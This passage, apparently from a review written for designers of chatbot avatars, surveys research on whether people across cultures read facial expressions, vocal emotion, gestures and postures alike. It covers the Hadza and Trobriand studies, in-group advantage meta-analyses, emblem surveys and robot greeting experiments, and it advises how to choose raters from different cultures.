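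The choice of photographs in the Hadza study also favoured the American comparison group, because the researchers kept only faces in which at least 75% of an American online sample saw the intended emotion. This doesn't explain why the Hadza agreed so little among themselves. In *Recognizing spontaneous facial expressions of emotion in a small-scale society* (2017), 32 Trobriand adolescents judged spontaneous expressions that Ekman had photographed among the Fore. The Hadza paper also lists this study among those that failed to find the predicted emotions, so the use of American actors can't fully explain such failures.

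### A gasp that looks like a threat

Low agreement could mean that people find a face unclear. A group that confidently reads the same face as something else is a more serious challenge to basic emotion theory. Ekman himself said it would count against universality if most people in one country saw one emotion in an expression and most people in another country saw a different one. Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli (2023) argue in *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* that the gasping face has met this condition.

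In *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society* (2016), Crivelli, Russell and colleagues asked 58 Trobriand and 58 Spanish adolescents which of four faces belonged to someone about to attack. Of the Trobriand participants, 78% chose the gasp and 16% the scowl. The Spanish participants most often chose the scowl, at 47%.

Local beliefs may explain the Trobriand choice. In interviews for *A Multidisciplinary Approach to Research in Small-Scale Societies* (Crivelli, Jarillo and Fridlund, 2016), Trobriand Islanders associated wide-open eyes with anger or supernatural beings. Adults imitate the wide eyes of evil spirits to frighten children, and carvers give flying witches large glowing eyes and gaping mouths. These threatening faces can look like frightened ones, so someone who grows up with them has good reason to see a threat in a frightened face.

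The result is striking, but it doesn't quite meet Ekman's condition because the question about an attack concerned what the person would do, not what the person felt. In a separate test with 36 other Trobriand adolescents, 56% (only about 20 people) chose the gasp for anger, and the group also chose it for fear more often than any other face. In the larger pointing study, the gasp made up only 30% of the answers for anger. Suttie (2017) reports that the psychologist Disa Sauter has also questioned the consistency of the Trobriand findings. The studies differed in their participants' ages and procedures, so a third study with direct questions about emotion would be more useful than further argument about these two.

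Even the weaker conclusion matters for an avatar. If a designer uses the gasp to show that the chatbot is alarmed on the user's behalf, some viewers may see it as hostile. A rating scale for "intensity of fear" would not reveal the misreading, because it assumes that people see fear.

### Millions of faces

Gallant and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of how people in different cultures produce expressions, rather than how they read them. They conclude that people produce expressions in largely the same way across cultures, with cultural variations that differ between posed and spontaneous expressions. At the 2004 Olympics, for instance, 84 medallists and fifth-place finishers from many countries made similar faces when they won or lost. In a laboratory study, however, Japanese participants smiled to hide negative feelings when a high-status experimenter was in the room, while Americans kept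 the same expression.

The review includes two very large studies. One covers 740,984 adults in 12 countries, and the other draws on 7.2 million images and videos from web searches across 30 countries and territories. Spanish is a main language in 21 of those 30 places, so the collection is less varied than you would expect from the number of countries.

A study's size also cannot settle what an expression means to the people who see it. Software can count how often people raise the corners of their lips or lower their brows, and researchers can compare those counts across countries, but someone has to decide which emotions the movements are labeled as. Patterson and colleagues point out that developers of emotion software often train it on posed faces from the basic-emotion tradition. A program trained to label every gasp "fear" would use that label even where Trobriand Islanders see a threat.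 Its results would then show people in the Trobriand Islands and Spain expressing fear with the same face.

Researchers can also introduce labels when they collect the faces. One study in the review used images found by searching for keywords such as "happy" and "happily disgusted". Such a search returns faces that someone has already connected with the word, so their resemblance partly reflects how people tag pictures. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking people in each country to label the faces independently, without a fixed list, before comparing the results. They could then train software on each country's labels to test whether a gasp means the same thing in each place.

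### What would settle the dispute

The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. The Paul Ekman Group describes facial expressions as "both universal and culture-specific". Gendron and other constructionists accept that people across cultures may use similar concepts of pleasure and displeasure to make sense of a face. Both sides also accept that cultures teach people when to show an emotion, and both views are compatible with people reading emotions somewhat better in members of their own culture.

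Researchers still disagree about whether people with little outside contact can tell apart emotions that share valence and arousal, such as anger, fear and disgust. The existing evidence gives the universalist view weak support. The Hadza as a group beat chance on fear and anger even in the hardest trials, but their advantage over guessing was small and depended on the task.

A better test would use spontaneous facial expressions from the participants' own community and ask people both to name the emotions and to choose between closely matched faces. If people with little schooling agreed on anger and fear in both tasks and read outsiders' faces the same way, the results would lend much support to basic emotion theory. Constructionists would have much stronger evidence if those people agreed with each other but not with outsiders. If they agreed only on whether a face showed a pleasant or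 unpleasant feeling, it would be hard to maintain that emotions have distinct universal signals.

Researchers are running out of isolated societies to study. At the time of the Hadza study in 2016, fewer than about 150 adults were available to take part, and schools, missionaries and other outsiders were reaching more of them. Most chatbot users already have far more contact with other cultures than the Hadza did. The high agreement that Ekman and Izard found in literate societies is therefore a better guide than the Hadza results to how users will read an avatar's broad smile or scowl, whether that agreement comes from biology or from films.

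## How much does it help to share a culture with the person expressing?

Most people in literate societies can recognise a posed smile or scowl from another country, but they often do slightly better with faces from their own. The in-group advantage is the extra accuracy that remains after researchers adjust for how well the perceivers read emotion overall and how easy the expressers are to read overall. An advantage of one point would hardly justify the cost of recruiting a second panel of raters, but with an advantage of ten points, a display that looks clearly sad to one panel could look ambiguous to another.

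### Emotion dialects

The psychologists Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady explain the advantage of sharing a culture with dialect theory. They compare emotional expression to a universal language with regional dialects. An emotion dialect is a culture's learned variation on an expression. Outsiders can usually read it, but they make more mistakes because they know it less well.

Small cultural differences in expression cause the most trouble when two expressions already look alike. In *Toward a Dialect Theory*, Elfenbein, Beaupré and colleagues (2007) describe a French speaker in the United States who said that she had knitted her sweater on the "sheep". She meant "ship", and her pronunciation caused confusion only because English has both words. Similarly, fear and surprise both involve raised brows and wide eyes, and people confuse them even within one culture. A smile is harder to mistake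 for another expression, so people usually recognise happiness even when the smile looks unfamiliar.

A dialect is different from a display rule, such as the rule that boys shouldn't cry. If two women from different countries both show their sadness freely, but one frowns and the other tilts her head, they are using different dialects.

### The 2002 meta-analysis

The main evidence for the advantage is *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* (Elfenbein and Ambady, 2002), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others). It found that people everywhere recognised emotions at better than chance, and did better when the expresser belonged to their own national, ethnic or regional group. The analysis covered 97 studies and found an average advantage of 9.3 percentage points, according to *Methodological Requirements to Test a Possible In-Group Advantage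 in Judging Emotions* (Matsumoto, 2002).

The gap was somewhat wider for posed photographs of the six basic emotions. *Basic emotion method used on non-Western samples*, a note on the website How Emotions Are Made, reports average agreement of just under 80% for faces from the perceiver's own culture and 68% for faces from other cultures.

The advantage also varied by emotion, from smallest for happiness and anger to largest for fear and disgust. For happiness, it also differed greatly by channel. People recognised happiness most easily in faces, where the advantage was smallest, and least easily in voices, where the advantage was largest. Raters from another culture may therefore be good enough to check an avatar's smile but miss the happiness in its voice.

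Elfenbein and Ambady found a smaller in-group advantage between groups with more contact, which they measured by whether the groups lived in the same nation, how close together they lived and how much they telephoned each other. Minorities were also better at reading majority groups than majority groups were at reading them. Dialect theory can explain this, because members of a minority usually see far more majority faces than majority members see minority faces. But groups that live close together often share languages, schools and television, so these comparisons alone can't show that contact made people more accurate.

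In 66 of the 97 studies, several groups judged a single set of expressions, such as photographs of Americans. Only 21 had a balanced design, in which people from each culture judged expressions from their own culture and from the others.

### Separating shared culture from general skill

Researchers need a balanced design because one group may simply be better at the test. The accuracies in this table are invented to show how the calculation works.

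| | Expressers from culture 1 | Expressers from culture 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceivers from culture 1 | 80% | 66% |
| Perceivers from culture 2 | 70% | 74% |

To find the in-group advantage, average the two scores for people judging their own culture, and subtract the average of the other two:

own culture: (80 + 74) / 2 = 77

other culture: (66 + 70) / 2 = 68

in-group advantage: 77 − 68 = 9 points

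If the researchers had shown only expressers from culture 1, perceivers from culture 1 would have scored 80% and those from culture 2 would have scored 70%, a gap of 10 points. One of those points comes from general skill, because perceivers from culture 1 average 73% across both sets of expressions and those from culture 2 average 72%. If the researchers had shown only expressers from culture 2, this difference in skill would instead have reduced the gap by one point, to 8 points.

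A study with only one group of perceivers can be even more misleading. In the table, perceivers from culture 1 score 14 points higher on their own culture than on the other, while perceivers from culture 2 score only 4 points higher on theirs. The gaps differ because expressers from culture 1 are easier to read, by an average of 5 points across both groups of perceivers.

Bonassi, Ghilardi and colleagues (2021), in *The Recognition of Cross-Cultural Emotional Faces Is Affected by Intensity and Ethnicity*, tested 27 participants, all Japanese, who judged ambiguous expressions more accurately on Caucasian faces than on Japanese ones. This may reflect an advantage for outsiders, or the Caucasian expressions may just have been clearer, since the two sets of faces came from different collections. Testing Caucasian perceivers as well could have settled the question. Elfenbein, Mandal and colleagues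 (2002), in *Cross-Cultural Patterns in Emotion Recognition*, avoided the problem by having American, Indian and Japanese participants judge faces from all three cultures.

### Matsumoto's objection

David Matsumoto, a psychologist who studies culture and emotion, argued that most of the studies in the meta-analysis couldn't test for an in-group advantage. He wanted studies to use balanced designs and equivalent expressions. For expressions to be equivalent, people from both cultures must move the same facial muscles by the same amount, so that their faces differ only in features that show where they come from. Otherwise, he argued, a difference in accuracy may come from the photographs instead of how people judge them.

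When Matsumoto recalculated the average from the balanced comparisons alone, the advantage fell from 9.3 points to 3.0. Elfenbein and Ambady had concluded that study design did not appear to affect the size of the advantage. The recalculated figure is too imprecise to settle the disagreement. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 9 points, so the balanced studies are compatible with no advantage or with one almost as large as the original estimate.

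Matsumoto had already made a set of equivalent expressions with Paul Ekman. They took about 5,000 photographs and kept 56, half of Japanese people and half of Caucasians, with the same muscle movements at the same intensity for each emotion. American participants recognised anger in 89% of judgments of the Caucasian faces and 85% of the Japanese faces. Japanese participants recognised it in 75% and 61%, respectively. The Americans did better on both sets, so their higher score on Caucasian faces was not evidence of an in-group advantage. The two-by-two calculation gives an average of about −1.5 points across all seven emotions in the set.

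Elfenbein and Ambady defended their conclusion in the same issue of the journal. The central answer, which Elfenbein and her colleagues develop in *Toward a Dialect Theory*, is that using equivalent expressions across cultures removes the differences that cause the advantage. If a study tested whether Scots understand Scottish speakers better than Texans do, but had every speaker imitate a London newsreader, the Scots would probably have no advantage. That result wouldn't mean that Scottish accents don't exist.

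Matsumoto acknowledged this possibility in a footnote. He replied that researchers would first have to show that cultures express emotions differently and then vary those differences systematically in a test of perceivers.

Both sides have a point, because they are asking different questions. Standardised photographs of equivalent expressions suit a researcher who wants to know whether people judge foreigners differently when the expression is the same. But a developer whose avatar copies American actors needs to know how people respond to those actors' own expressions, including any American dialect, and standardised photographs don't show these.

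### Quebec and Gabon

Elfenbein and her colleagues then measured the differences directly. They recruited 30 students in Quebec and 30 in Gabon, all of whom had spoken French since early childhood. Each student posed ten emotions so that friends would easily understand them. The students could practise in a mirror and rang a bell when they were satisfied. The experimenters stayed out of sight and gave no advice. A trained coder then recorded which facial muscles each student had used.

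The two groups moved their faces in largely the same way, but for seven of the ten emotions their muscle movements differed enough to tell the groups apart statistically. The researchers then showed the photographs to 40 new students in each country, who chose one of ten emotion words for each face.

| Emotion | Main difference between the poses | In-group advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Contempt | 67% in Quebec frowned; 70% in Gabon raised the upper lip | 14 points |
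| Disgust | No reliable overall difference | 10 points |
| Serenity | 93% in Quebec smiled; 17% in Gabon did | 8 points |
| Sadness | 67% in Quebec frowned; 67% in Gabon turned, tilted or raised the head | 5 points |
| Fear | No reliable overall difference | 3 points |
| Happiness | Open-mouthed smiles were more common in Gabon | 0 points |

Across all ten emotions, the in-group advantage was 5 points. Quebec perceivers scored 46% on Quebec faces and 39% on Gabonese faces, while Gabonese perceivers scored 36% on Quebec faces and 39% on Gabonese faces. If the researchers had shown only the Quebec faces, they would have reported a 10-point gap between the two groups, and if they had shown only the Gabonese faces, they would have reported no gap.

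The emotions with larger differences in muscle movement generally had a larger advantage, as dialect theory predicts. Happiness is an exception, probably because few other words on the list could fit a smiling face. Disgust is harder to explain, because students in the two countries posed it in much the same way, yet it had the second-largest advantage. The muscle codes may have missed differences in strength, or something other than dialect may have affected the answers.

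Elfenbein and colleagues also tested whether people did better with faces that looked like their own. How Emotions Are Made attributes the advantage of sharing a culture to greater experience with the structure of faces from one's own culture. If that were the whole explanation, Quebec students should have read white faces relatively better, and Gabonese students Black faces, even when everyone made the same expression. With 48 such photographs, the advantage was 0 points. This supports dialect theory, but the test included only eight photographs for each of six emotions, and a larger set might have revealed a small effect of facial appearance.

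### An angry face from Japan

The gap between cultures can be much larger for individual displays than it is on average. Lyons (2021), in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*, describes a photograph of a Japanese woman posing anger. In a study that compared Japanese and American participants, 82% of the Japanese called it anger, but only 34% of the Americans did. For a photograph of another woman posing disgust, the figures were 66% and 18%.

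Both photographs come from a collection that Michael Lyons and two colleagues made in 1996. Ten women posed in front of a semi-reflective plastic pane and took the pictures themselves by remote control. Nobody told them which muscles to move, and the researchers kept nearly all the pictures, so the collection preserves the women's own ways of posing.

A gap of 48 points is far larger than any average advantage in this literature. But Lyons chose the photograph as an example of cultural differences, so it can't show how large the gap usually is. The result also combines the effect of shared culture with any general difference in skill between Japanese and American participants. On Matsumoto's standardised Japanese faces, Americans recognised anger more often than Japanese participants did.

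Sharing a culture didn't guarantee recognition in Lyons's collection either. The 60 Japanese women who rated the photographs gave fear the highest rating for only a quarter of the fear poses. If raters who share the poser's culture don't see the intended emotion, the expression itself may be unclear, so an evaluator shouldn't assume the raters are at fault.

### Spontaneous expressions

People seldom pose their expressions in conversation, and studies of more natural expressions have had mixed results. *Testing the Ingroup Advantage in Emotion Perception* (Cong, Yurdum et al., 2025) reviews three earlier tests, each with a complication.

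- In a 2009 study of Olympic athletes, Matsumoto's team found no advantage. Only three of the 15 "American" expressions came from Americans, and the team had chosen expressions that matched standard patterns.
- In a 2013 study, researchers found an advantage when White and Asian Americans recalled events from their lives, but none with posed photographs. The posed photographs were Matsumoto's standardised set, which left little room for dialects.
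- In a 2024 study with Canadian and Chinese participants, researchers found an advantage for both posed and spontaneous expressions, but they tested only anger and disgust.

Cong and colleagues ran a much larger balanced test. Dutch and Chinese volunteers described times when they had felt each of eight emotions, and then picked the few seconds of video that best showed each one. They also posed the same emotions without speaking. The researchers removed the sound from all the clips and showed 64 of them to each of 762 Dutch and 738 Chinese perceivers, who chose from a list of eight emotions.

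Chinese perceivers did not outscore Dutch perceivers on Chinese faces, though the researchers had expected each group to do better on its own culture's expressions. For posed clips, the Dutch outscored the Chinese by about 5 points on Dutch faces and about 2 points on Chinese faces. For spontaneous clips, the Dutch led by about 2 points on Dutch faces, with no significant difference on Chinese faces. Both groups found the Chinese poses easier to read than the Dutch ones.

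Cong and colleagues describe this as no mutual in-group advantage, meaning that the two groups didn't each outscore the other on their own faces. The two-by-two calculation still gives a small advantage of less than 2 points for the posed clips, because the Dutch lead was larger on Dutch faces than on Chinese ones. For the spontaneous clips, the advantage is about half a point and not statistically significant. Both figures are well below the 9 points that the researchers had used to plan the size of the study.

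The Dutch may have scored higher overall because the task was forced choice. Cong and colleagues suggest that this format favours people who expect a face to show a single emotion, and East Asian perceivers are more likely to see several at once. A Chinese rater who sees both sadness and compassion has to choose one, and the scoring may count that choice as a mistake.

The 9.3-point average now looks too high as a general estimate for faces, but one large Dutch–Chinese study can't replace it. *Meta-analysis on emotion recognition from facial expressions* is a May 2024 request from Cong, Fischer and colleagues for unpublished data from studies since 2002. Elfenbein is on the team. Unpublished data should help, since researchers may be less likely to publish a study that finds no advantage. The team also accepts studies with only one group of perceivers or one set of expressions, so it will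 need to analyse the balanced studies separately.

### Ratings that change over time

Accuracy scores also require a correct answer, which natural behaviour often doesn't have. *Cross-Cultural Patterns in Dynamic Ratings of Positive and Negative Natural Emotional Behaviour* (Sneddon, McKeown and colleagues, 2011) used continuous ratings of emotion instead. Participants from Northern Ireland, Serbia, Guatemala and Peru watched 12 clips of people in the United Kingdom having emotional conversations. As they watched, they each moved a dot along a scale from "very strongly negative" to "very strongly positive". The researchers filtered the sound so that the words were unintelligible but most of the tone and rhythm remained.

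All four groups agreed on whether each clip was positive or negative overall. Their ratings also tended to rise and fall at the same moments, although the Peruvian ratings changed differently in one clip. The groups differed more in how strong they thought the emotion was. Northern Irish participants gave the most positive ratings for all five positive clips and the most negative ratings for four of the seven negative ones.

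Northern Irish viewers may have picked up subtleties that the others missed. Sneddon and colleagues also suggest that people in Northern Ireland are less demonstrative than Serbs, so they may see stronger feeling in a modest display. A habit of using the ends of the scale could have the same effect, but it would probably have affected every clip, and the Northern Irish ratings were the mildest for one of the negative clips. Because everyone in the clips lived in the UK, the study can't separate the benefit of a shared culture from the way each group rates people in general.

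These results suggest that foreign raters may be able to tell when a chatbot's avatar starts to look upset, but may misjudge how upset it looks to local users.

### Voices and cultural distance

Sharing a culture may help more consistently with voices than with faces. In Matsumoto's reanalysis, six studies accounted for most of the effect, and five of them used voices. He suggested that the advantage might be greatest when an expression is neither very clear nor very unclear. Familiarity could help a listener recognise slight annoyance in a voice, for example, whereas almost everyone recognises a broad smile and nobody can interpret a meaningless noise.

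Laukka and Elfenbein (2021), in *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression*, combined 37 studies of speech or wordless vocal sounds, with expressers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44. Listeners recognised a wide range of positive and negative emotions from other cultures at rates better than chance, but they were more accurate within their own culture.

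The in-group advantage was larger when the two cultures were further apart. Laukka and Elfenbein measured distance with Hofstede's cultural dimensions, which score countries on values such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Elfenbein and Ambady (2003) had already found support for this in data from four large studies, in *Cultural similarity's consequences*. The difference between the two cultures' scores helped predict the advantage, but a culture's own scores did not predict how accurate its members were.

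A company that can't recruit listeners in a particular country might therefore recruit them in a culturally similar one. The distance scores are only a rough guide, though. In Sneddon and colleagues' study, the Serbian ratings differed most from the Northern Irish ones, even though Guatemala and Peru are further away and score lower on individualism.

### Contact, residence abroad and training

If unfamiliar dialects cause the in-group advantage, people should be able to learn them. Elfenbein and colleagues cite evidence that the advantage is smaller among people who attend university abroad. It also shrinks after participants receive feedback on their answers. The feedback result is more convincing, because people who choose to study abroad may already have been better at reading foreigners' emotions.

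Familiarity is probably only part of the reason people read emotion better in their own group. *Visual processing and emotion perception from ingroup and outgroup facial expressions* cites experiments that found this advantage even though everyone shared a culture and language. In some of these experiments, the researchers had created the groups. People may pay more attention to those they see as part of their group, and learning a dialect wouldn't change that.

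These findings make nationality a crude way to match raters. Gallant and colleagues point out in their review of how people produce expressions that researchers often use nationality in place of culture and overlook differences within a country. They also warn that international students' accuracy may change quickly as they adapt to a new country. For example, a Japanese graduate student who has lived in Boston for six years may read an American face very differently from someone who has never left Osaka, so a Boston laboratory that recruits such students may be wrong to treat them as a Japanese panel.

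Race isn't a reliable substitute for shared culture either. *Cultural in-group advantage* reports a study in which 234 African American, European American, and international students from Africa and Europe judged the faces and voices of African Americans and European Americans. The students were sometimes better at judging people who shared their culture, but less often better at judging people who shared their race. An evaluator who needs listeners familiar with African American speech shouldn't assume that a student from Ghana is suitable.

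Cong and colleagues limited exposure to other cultures by accepting only perceivers who had grown up in the Netherlands or China and had lived abroad for no more than six months. A similar rule would suit a company that wants to know how a voice based on American actors will sound to people in Japan who have had little contact with Americans. But if many of the intended users have studied in the United States or watch American television every day, the rule would exclude the raters most like them.

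Evaluators could ask raters where they grew up, where they have lived since, and whose films and voices they know well. They could then check whether ratings of the same display differ with exposure to the culture. To find out whether an avatar expresses sadness the way its American actors do, a company could use Japanese raters who have lived in the United States for years, or perhaps train others with feedback. Trained raters would be a poor choice for predicting how customers in Japan will react, because those customers won't have had the training.

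## Do gestures and postures carry the same emotion everywhere?

People are usually somewhat less accurate at reading expressions from another culture. An unfamiliar hand gesture can cause a worse mistake, because someone may confidently read an insult as praise. Other bodily signals, such as slumped shoulders, seem to take much less local knowledge to interpret.

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of movement. Emblems are gestures with a fixed meaning that fits in a word or short phrase, such as a thumbs-up for "good". Illustrators accompany speech, as when a speaker points at an object or spreads her hands to show its size. Both terms come from a classification by Ekman and Friesen. *Evaluation of Cultural Competence of Vision-Language Models* (2025) summarises this classification and adds that emblems are especially open to different readings across cultures. A posture is the position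 of the whole body and usually doesn't stand for a particular word.

An avatar or a robot can use all of these. Even a text chatbot can use an emblem by sending a thumbs-up emoji.

### Emblems

People have to learn emblems because the shape of the hand doesn't determine the meaning. For example, crossed fingers mean "good luck" in Western countries because of an old Christian tradition, according to Humintell's *Searching for Universal Gestures*. Turning the hand can also change the meaning. In Britain, two fingers raised in a V mean victory if the palm faces outwards, but they are an insult if it faces the person making the sign. Outsiders can more easily understand emblems that imitate an action, such as eating or drinking.

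In a 2013 study, David Matsumoto and Hyi Sung Hwang compared emblems across world regions. They gave people a list of messages and asked for a gesture that expressed each one. They then showed the gestures to other people from the same region to check that they recognised the message. Humintell, a training company that Matsumoto directs, describes this method in *Cultural Gestures and Verbal Cues*.

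People in every region had gestures for insults, but the gestures differed. The same gesture could also have different meanings, such as a ring made with the thumb and index finger, which can mean "A-OK" or "money". Only South Asia had a gesture for an apology, only East Asia had one for hunger, and only the Middle East had one for "the day after tomorrow". The gestures that regions shared tended to carry simpler messages, according to Humintell's *Cultural Similarities and Differences in Emblematic Gestures* (2013). Because participants checked gestures from their own region, the comparison shows where outsiders could misread a gesture, but not how often they do.

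In an earlier survey, published in 1979, the zoologist Desmond Morris and his colleagues asked 1,200 people in 40 European cities about 20 gestures. People used some of them, including the ring and the thumbs-up, across large areas. Others, such as the cheek screw (twisting a fingertip against the cheek), were typical of Italy. The thumbs-up owed much of its popularity to American influence after the Second World War, so an emblem can be widely understood and still be learned. Its meaning can also spread further after a survey ends, so the 1979 results are a poor guide to how a 20-year-old in Athens reads a thumbs-up today.

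Evaluators who test emblems in several languages have to translate their meanings. *The Semiotics of French Gestures* describes a test of 34 French gestures with students in Budapest and Tokyo, for which translators looked for local phrases with almost the same meaning. A French phrase for being scared stiff became a Hungarian one about courage sinking into the legs. With a literal translation, students who understood a gesture could still have failed because of the wording.

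### Movements that accompany speech

Illustrators, the gestures that accompany speech, have no fixed meanings, but cultures differ in how much people move when they talk. *Toward an Asian-based bodily movement database for emotional communication* (Cheng, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which Japanese participants reported making fewer hand, arm and whole-body gestures than Americans in emotional situations. An avatar that gestures like an excited American may therefore look more agitated to Japanese users than its designers intended.

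Individual speakers also differ a great deal within each culture. Gjaci, Sgorbissa and Murino (2026), in *SICAGE*, collected TED talks by 764 people speaking Hindi, Italian, Japanese or Turkish. They trained a program to identify a speaker's group from movement alone and tested it on new speakers. It was right about 45% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A program given the speech and its transcript instead scored about 98%, as expected, since each group spoke a different language. Culture affects how people move when they speak, but it is a weak guide to how any one person will gesture.

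The movement program tracked only nine points on the upper body, and none past the wrists. It couldn't distinguish a thumbs-up from a ring gesture, so the 45% figure isn't evidence about emblems.

### Postures

A posture may be easier for outsiders to read because it partly shows what a body is ready to do. The neuroscientist Beatrice de Gelder argues that a frightened face shows only that there is a threat, while a frightened body can also show what the person is about to do. Kleinsmith and Bianchi-Berthouze's *Affective Body Expression Perception and Recognition* reviews experiments in which de Gelder and her colleagues paired faces with bodies that showed a different emotion. When a fearful face appeared on an angry body, for instance, the body influenced which emotion people saw.

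The survey also covers several studies in which observers agreed more about a body's arousal than about its valence. This is nearly the opposite of the Hadza results for faces, where a difference in valence helped participants most.

Pride is a good test case because its usual display involves much of the body. The person stands tall with an expanded chest, tilts the head slightly back, smiles a little, and puts the hands on the hips or raises the arms. In *The Nonverbal Expression of Pride*, Jessica Tracy and Richard Robins (2008) found that people in a highly isolated community in Burkina Faso, who could not read or write, reliably recognised this display, whether the person in the photograph was African or American. The participants were unlikely to have learned the display from Western films, so Tracy and Robins suggest that it may be universal.

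The result is stronger evidence than agreement between Americans and Italians, whom Tracy and Robins also tested. But an expanded chest could signal high status, so viewers may choose "pride" because the person looks important, without perceiving a feeling. The small smile also helps viewers rule out unpleasant emotions. Viewers who recognise pride in an avatar that has just solved a problem may also think it is boasting.

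Researchers have found less agreement for other bodily expressions. Cheng and colleagues describe a study in a remote Cambodian village, where participants watched Western performers shown only as moving points of light, with their faces and clothes hidden. The researchers concluded that culture-specific cues were critical for understanding the emotions. Cheng and colleagues also cite a study in which schoolchildren in the United States and mainland China perceived postures and gestures differently, but not facial expressions.

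Results within one country can look more uniform. *The expression of awe* describes a study with more than 2,700 full-body expressions of 34 emotional states. Asian American, Latin American and white European American participants all recognised awe about equally well, two and a half times as often as they would have by guessing. But all the raters were in the United States, so they may have learned the same displays from each other or from American television.

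### Postures on an avatar

In *Cross-cultural differences in recognizing affect from body posture*, Kleinsmith, De Silva and Bianchi-Berthouze (2006) removed the face, skin and clothes that might reveal where an expresser comes from. They used motion capture to record 13 people posing emotions and transferred the postures to a humanoid avatar with no face and no obvious gender or culture. Observers from Japan, Sri Lanka and the United States then judged still images of the avatar.

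Observers in all three groups identified the poser's intended emotion most often when the posture was sad or depressed. The Japanese observers did slightly better than the others on fear and anger. That could be an in-group advantage, because most of the posers were Japanese, but the experiment lacked the balanced set of posers needed to separate the effect of shared culture from that of the observers' general skill.

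Japanese observers also consistently rated the more animated postures as more intense than Sri Lankan or American observers did. Kleinsmith and colleagues suggest that the Japanese may believe a person's emotion is stronger than it appears. If Japanese people gesture less in emotional situations, a large movement would stand out more. A general habit of giving high ratings is a less likely explanation, since the difference concerned animated postures in particular.

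Christoph Bartneck and his colleagues (2004) found something similar with animated gestures by a Japanese artist. Dutch and Japanese viewers did not differ overall in how they interpreted the gestures, but Japanese women saw stronger emotion in some of them, such as a bow. For both kinds of avatar, a foreign panel could often have identified the emotion but still given the designer poor advice about how far to exaggerate it.

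### A robot that bows or raises its hand

Sometimes a gesture matters because of how comfortable it makes people. In *Cross-cultural study on human-robot greeting interaction*, Trovato, Zecca and colleagues (2013) showed 61 people in Egypt and Japan recordings of one humanoid robot in different colours, presented as a video call with two robots. The Japanese version bowed, said "Konnichi wa" and introduced itself in English with a Japanese accent. The Arabic version raised a hand, greeted the participant in Arabic, spoke English with an Arabic accent, and said goodbye with a hand on its heart and a nod.

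Egyptians with no experience of Japanese culture preferred the Arabic version, and Japanese participants with no experience of the Middle East preferred the Japanese one. People familiar with the other culture fell in between. Participants also rated the gesture, the greeting words and the English on five-point scales. The table gives the difference between the two robots' average scores.

| Participants | Greeting gesture | Greeting words | Spoken English |
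|---|---|---|---|
| 18 Japanese unfamiliar with the Middle East | Japanese version ahead by 0.56 | Japanese version ahead by 0.72 | Japanese version ahead by 0.11 |
| 12 Japanese familiar with or interested in the Middle East | Arabic version ahead by 0.25 | Arabic version ahead by 0.17 | Arabic version ahead by 0.42 |
| 13 Egyptians familiar with or interested in Japan | Arabic version ahead by 0.22 | Arabic version ahead by 0.08 | Arabic version ahead by 0.77 |
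| 18 Egyptians unfamiliar with Japan | Arabic version ahead by 0.17 | Arabic version ahead by 0.56 | Arabic version ahead by 1.39 |

For the Egyptians in the last row, the gesture made little difference compared with the English. Language and gesture changed together, so the participants may have judged the bow more harshly because they disliked the voice that came with it, or the other way round. Of the reasons participants gave for their preference, 42% concerned language or how easy the robot was to understand. Trovato and colleagues argue that language can't explain everything, but accept that a further experiment should have both robots speak a foreign language and vary only the movements.

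An examiner also counted frowns, head shakes and similar signs of discomfort. The Egyptians unfamiliar with Japan showed an average of 0.83 such signs with the Japanese version and 0.06 with the Arabic one. The Japanese participants unfamiliar with the Middle East showed 0.78 with the Arabic version and 0.33 with the Japanese one. Some described the Arabic version as "suspicious", "cold" or "scary", although the two robots looked almost the same. These counts may be unreliable, because the examiner ran the video and knew which robot was on the screen, and because a frown can also mean that someone didn't catch a word.

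The experiment is evidence that people prefer familiar manners. It can't show that they misread unfamiliar ones, because nobody asked the participants what emotion the robot was showing. An Egyptian who disliked the bow may still have understood that it was a polite greeting.

### Generated gestures in 2025 and 2026

Even in recent work, it is hard to find studies that ask people from several cultures to rate the same generated gestures and report each group's ratings separately. *SICAGE* comes close. Gjaci and colleagues used their collection of talks to generate gestures for the four groups of speakers, with and without information about culture. Twenty people from different cultural backgrounds then rated 32 clips, including some of real speakers, on scales from 0 to 10. The clips kept the original speech and had English subtitles.

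The best version with cultural information scored 6.16 for how well the gestures matched the speaker's culture, compared with 5.81 for the version without it. Gjaci and colleagues break down the results by the speakers' culture but not by the raters', so they can't show whether Japanese and Italian raters wanted different movements. The raters had watched two short talks from each culture beforehand to learn what its gestures looked like. A Turkish viewer who has watched Turkish people talk all her life could have very different expectations, and Gjaci and colleagues recommend that future studies use people who know the cultures better. The raters answered seven questions, none of which was about the emotion the speaker showed.

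Other developers have adapted a robot to one culture and tested it only there. *How Age Influences the Interpretation of Emotional Body Language in Humanoid Robots* (Consoli, Mattutino and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of NAO, a small humanoid robot, with its gestures adjusted to those common in Italy. Participants watched 13 silent animations and picked an emotion from a list of 11. University students were right 87% of the time, people aged 71 to 89 about 72%, and children 69%. Older participants recognised thoughtfulness 95% of the time but boredom and surprise only 40%.

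A panel of Italian students would have overestimated how well the robot works in a care home, even though their culture matched the robot's. The robot's eyes also glowed in a different colour for each emotion, and some of the colours came from the film *Inside Out*, in which Joy is yellow and Anger is red. A high score therefore doesn't prove that people could read the gesture by itself.

### Which movements most need local raters

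Raters from the users' culture are most necessary for emblems, because an outsider can't reliably discover a gesture's local meaning by looking at it. The panel can be small at first. If eight of ten people in the target country say a gesture is obscene, the designer should remove it, no matter how many Americans find it friendly. The evaluator should ask an open question, such as "What does this gesture mean?", before asking whether it looks natural or warm. The raters should also vary in age and background, since emblems can differ between groups within a country. A bow involves the whole body but has a conventional meaning, so it needs the same check.

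For illustrators, local raters matter most for judging how much gesturing is appropriate. People elsewhere who understand the speech can notice when a hand moves at the wrong moment, but they can't tell whether an avatar waves its arms too much for a bank in Osaka.

Using raters from a different culture than the users is least risky for an early check of a simple posture, such as whether a slumped avatar looks sad. Even then, the Japanese ratings of animated postures are a reason to ask local users how strong the emotion looks before finalizing the design.

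## Do raters in different countries agree about an artificial face?

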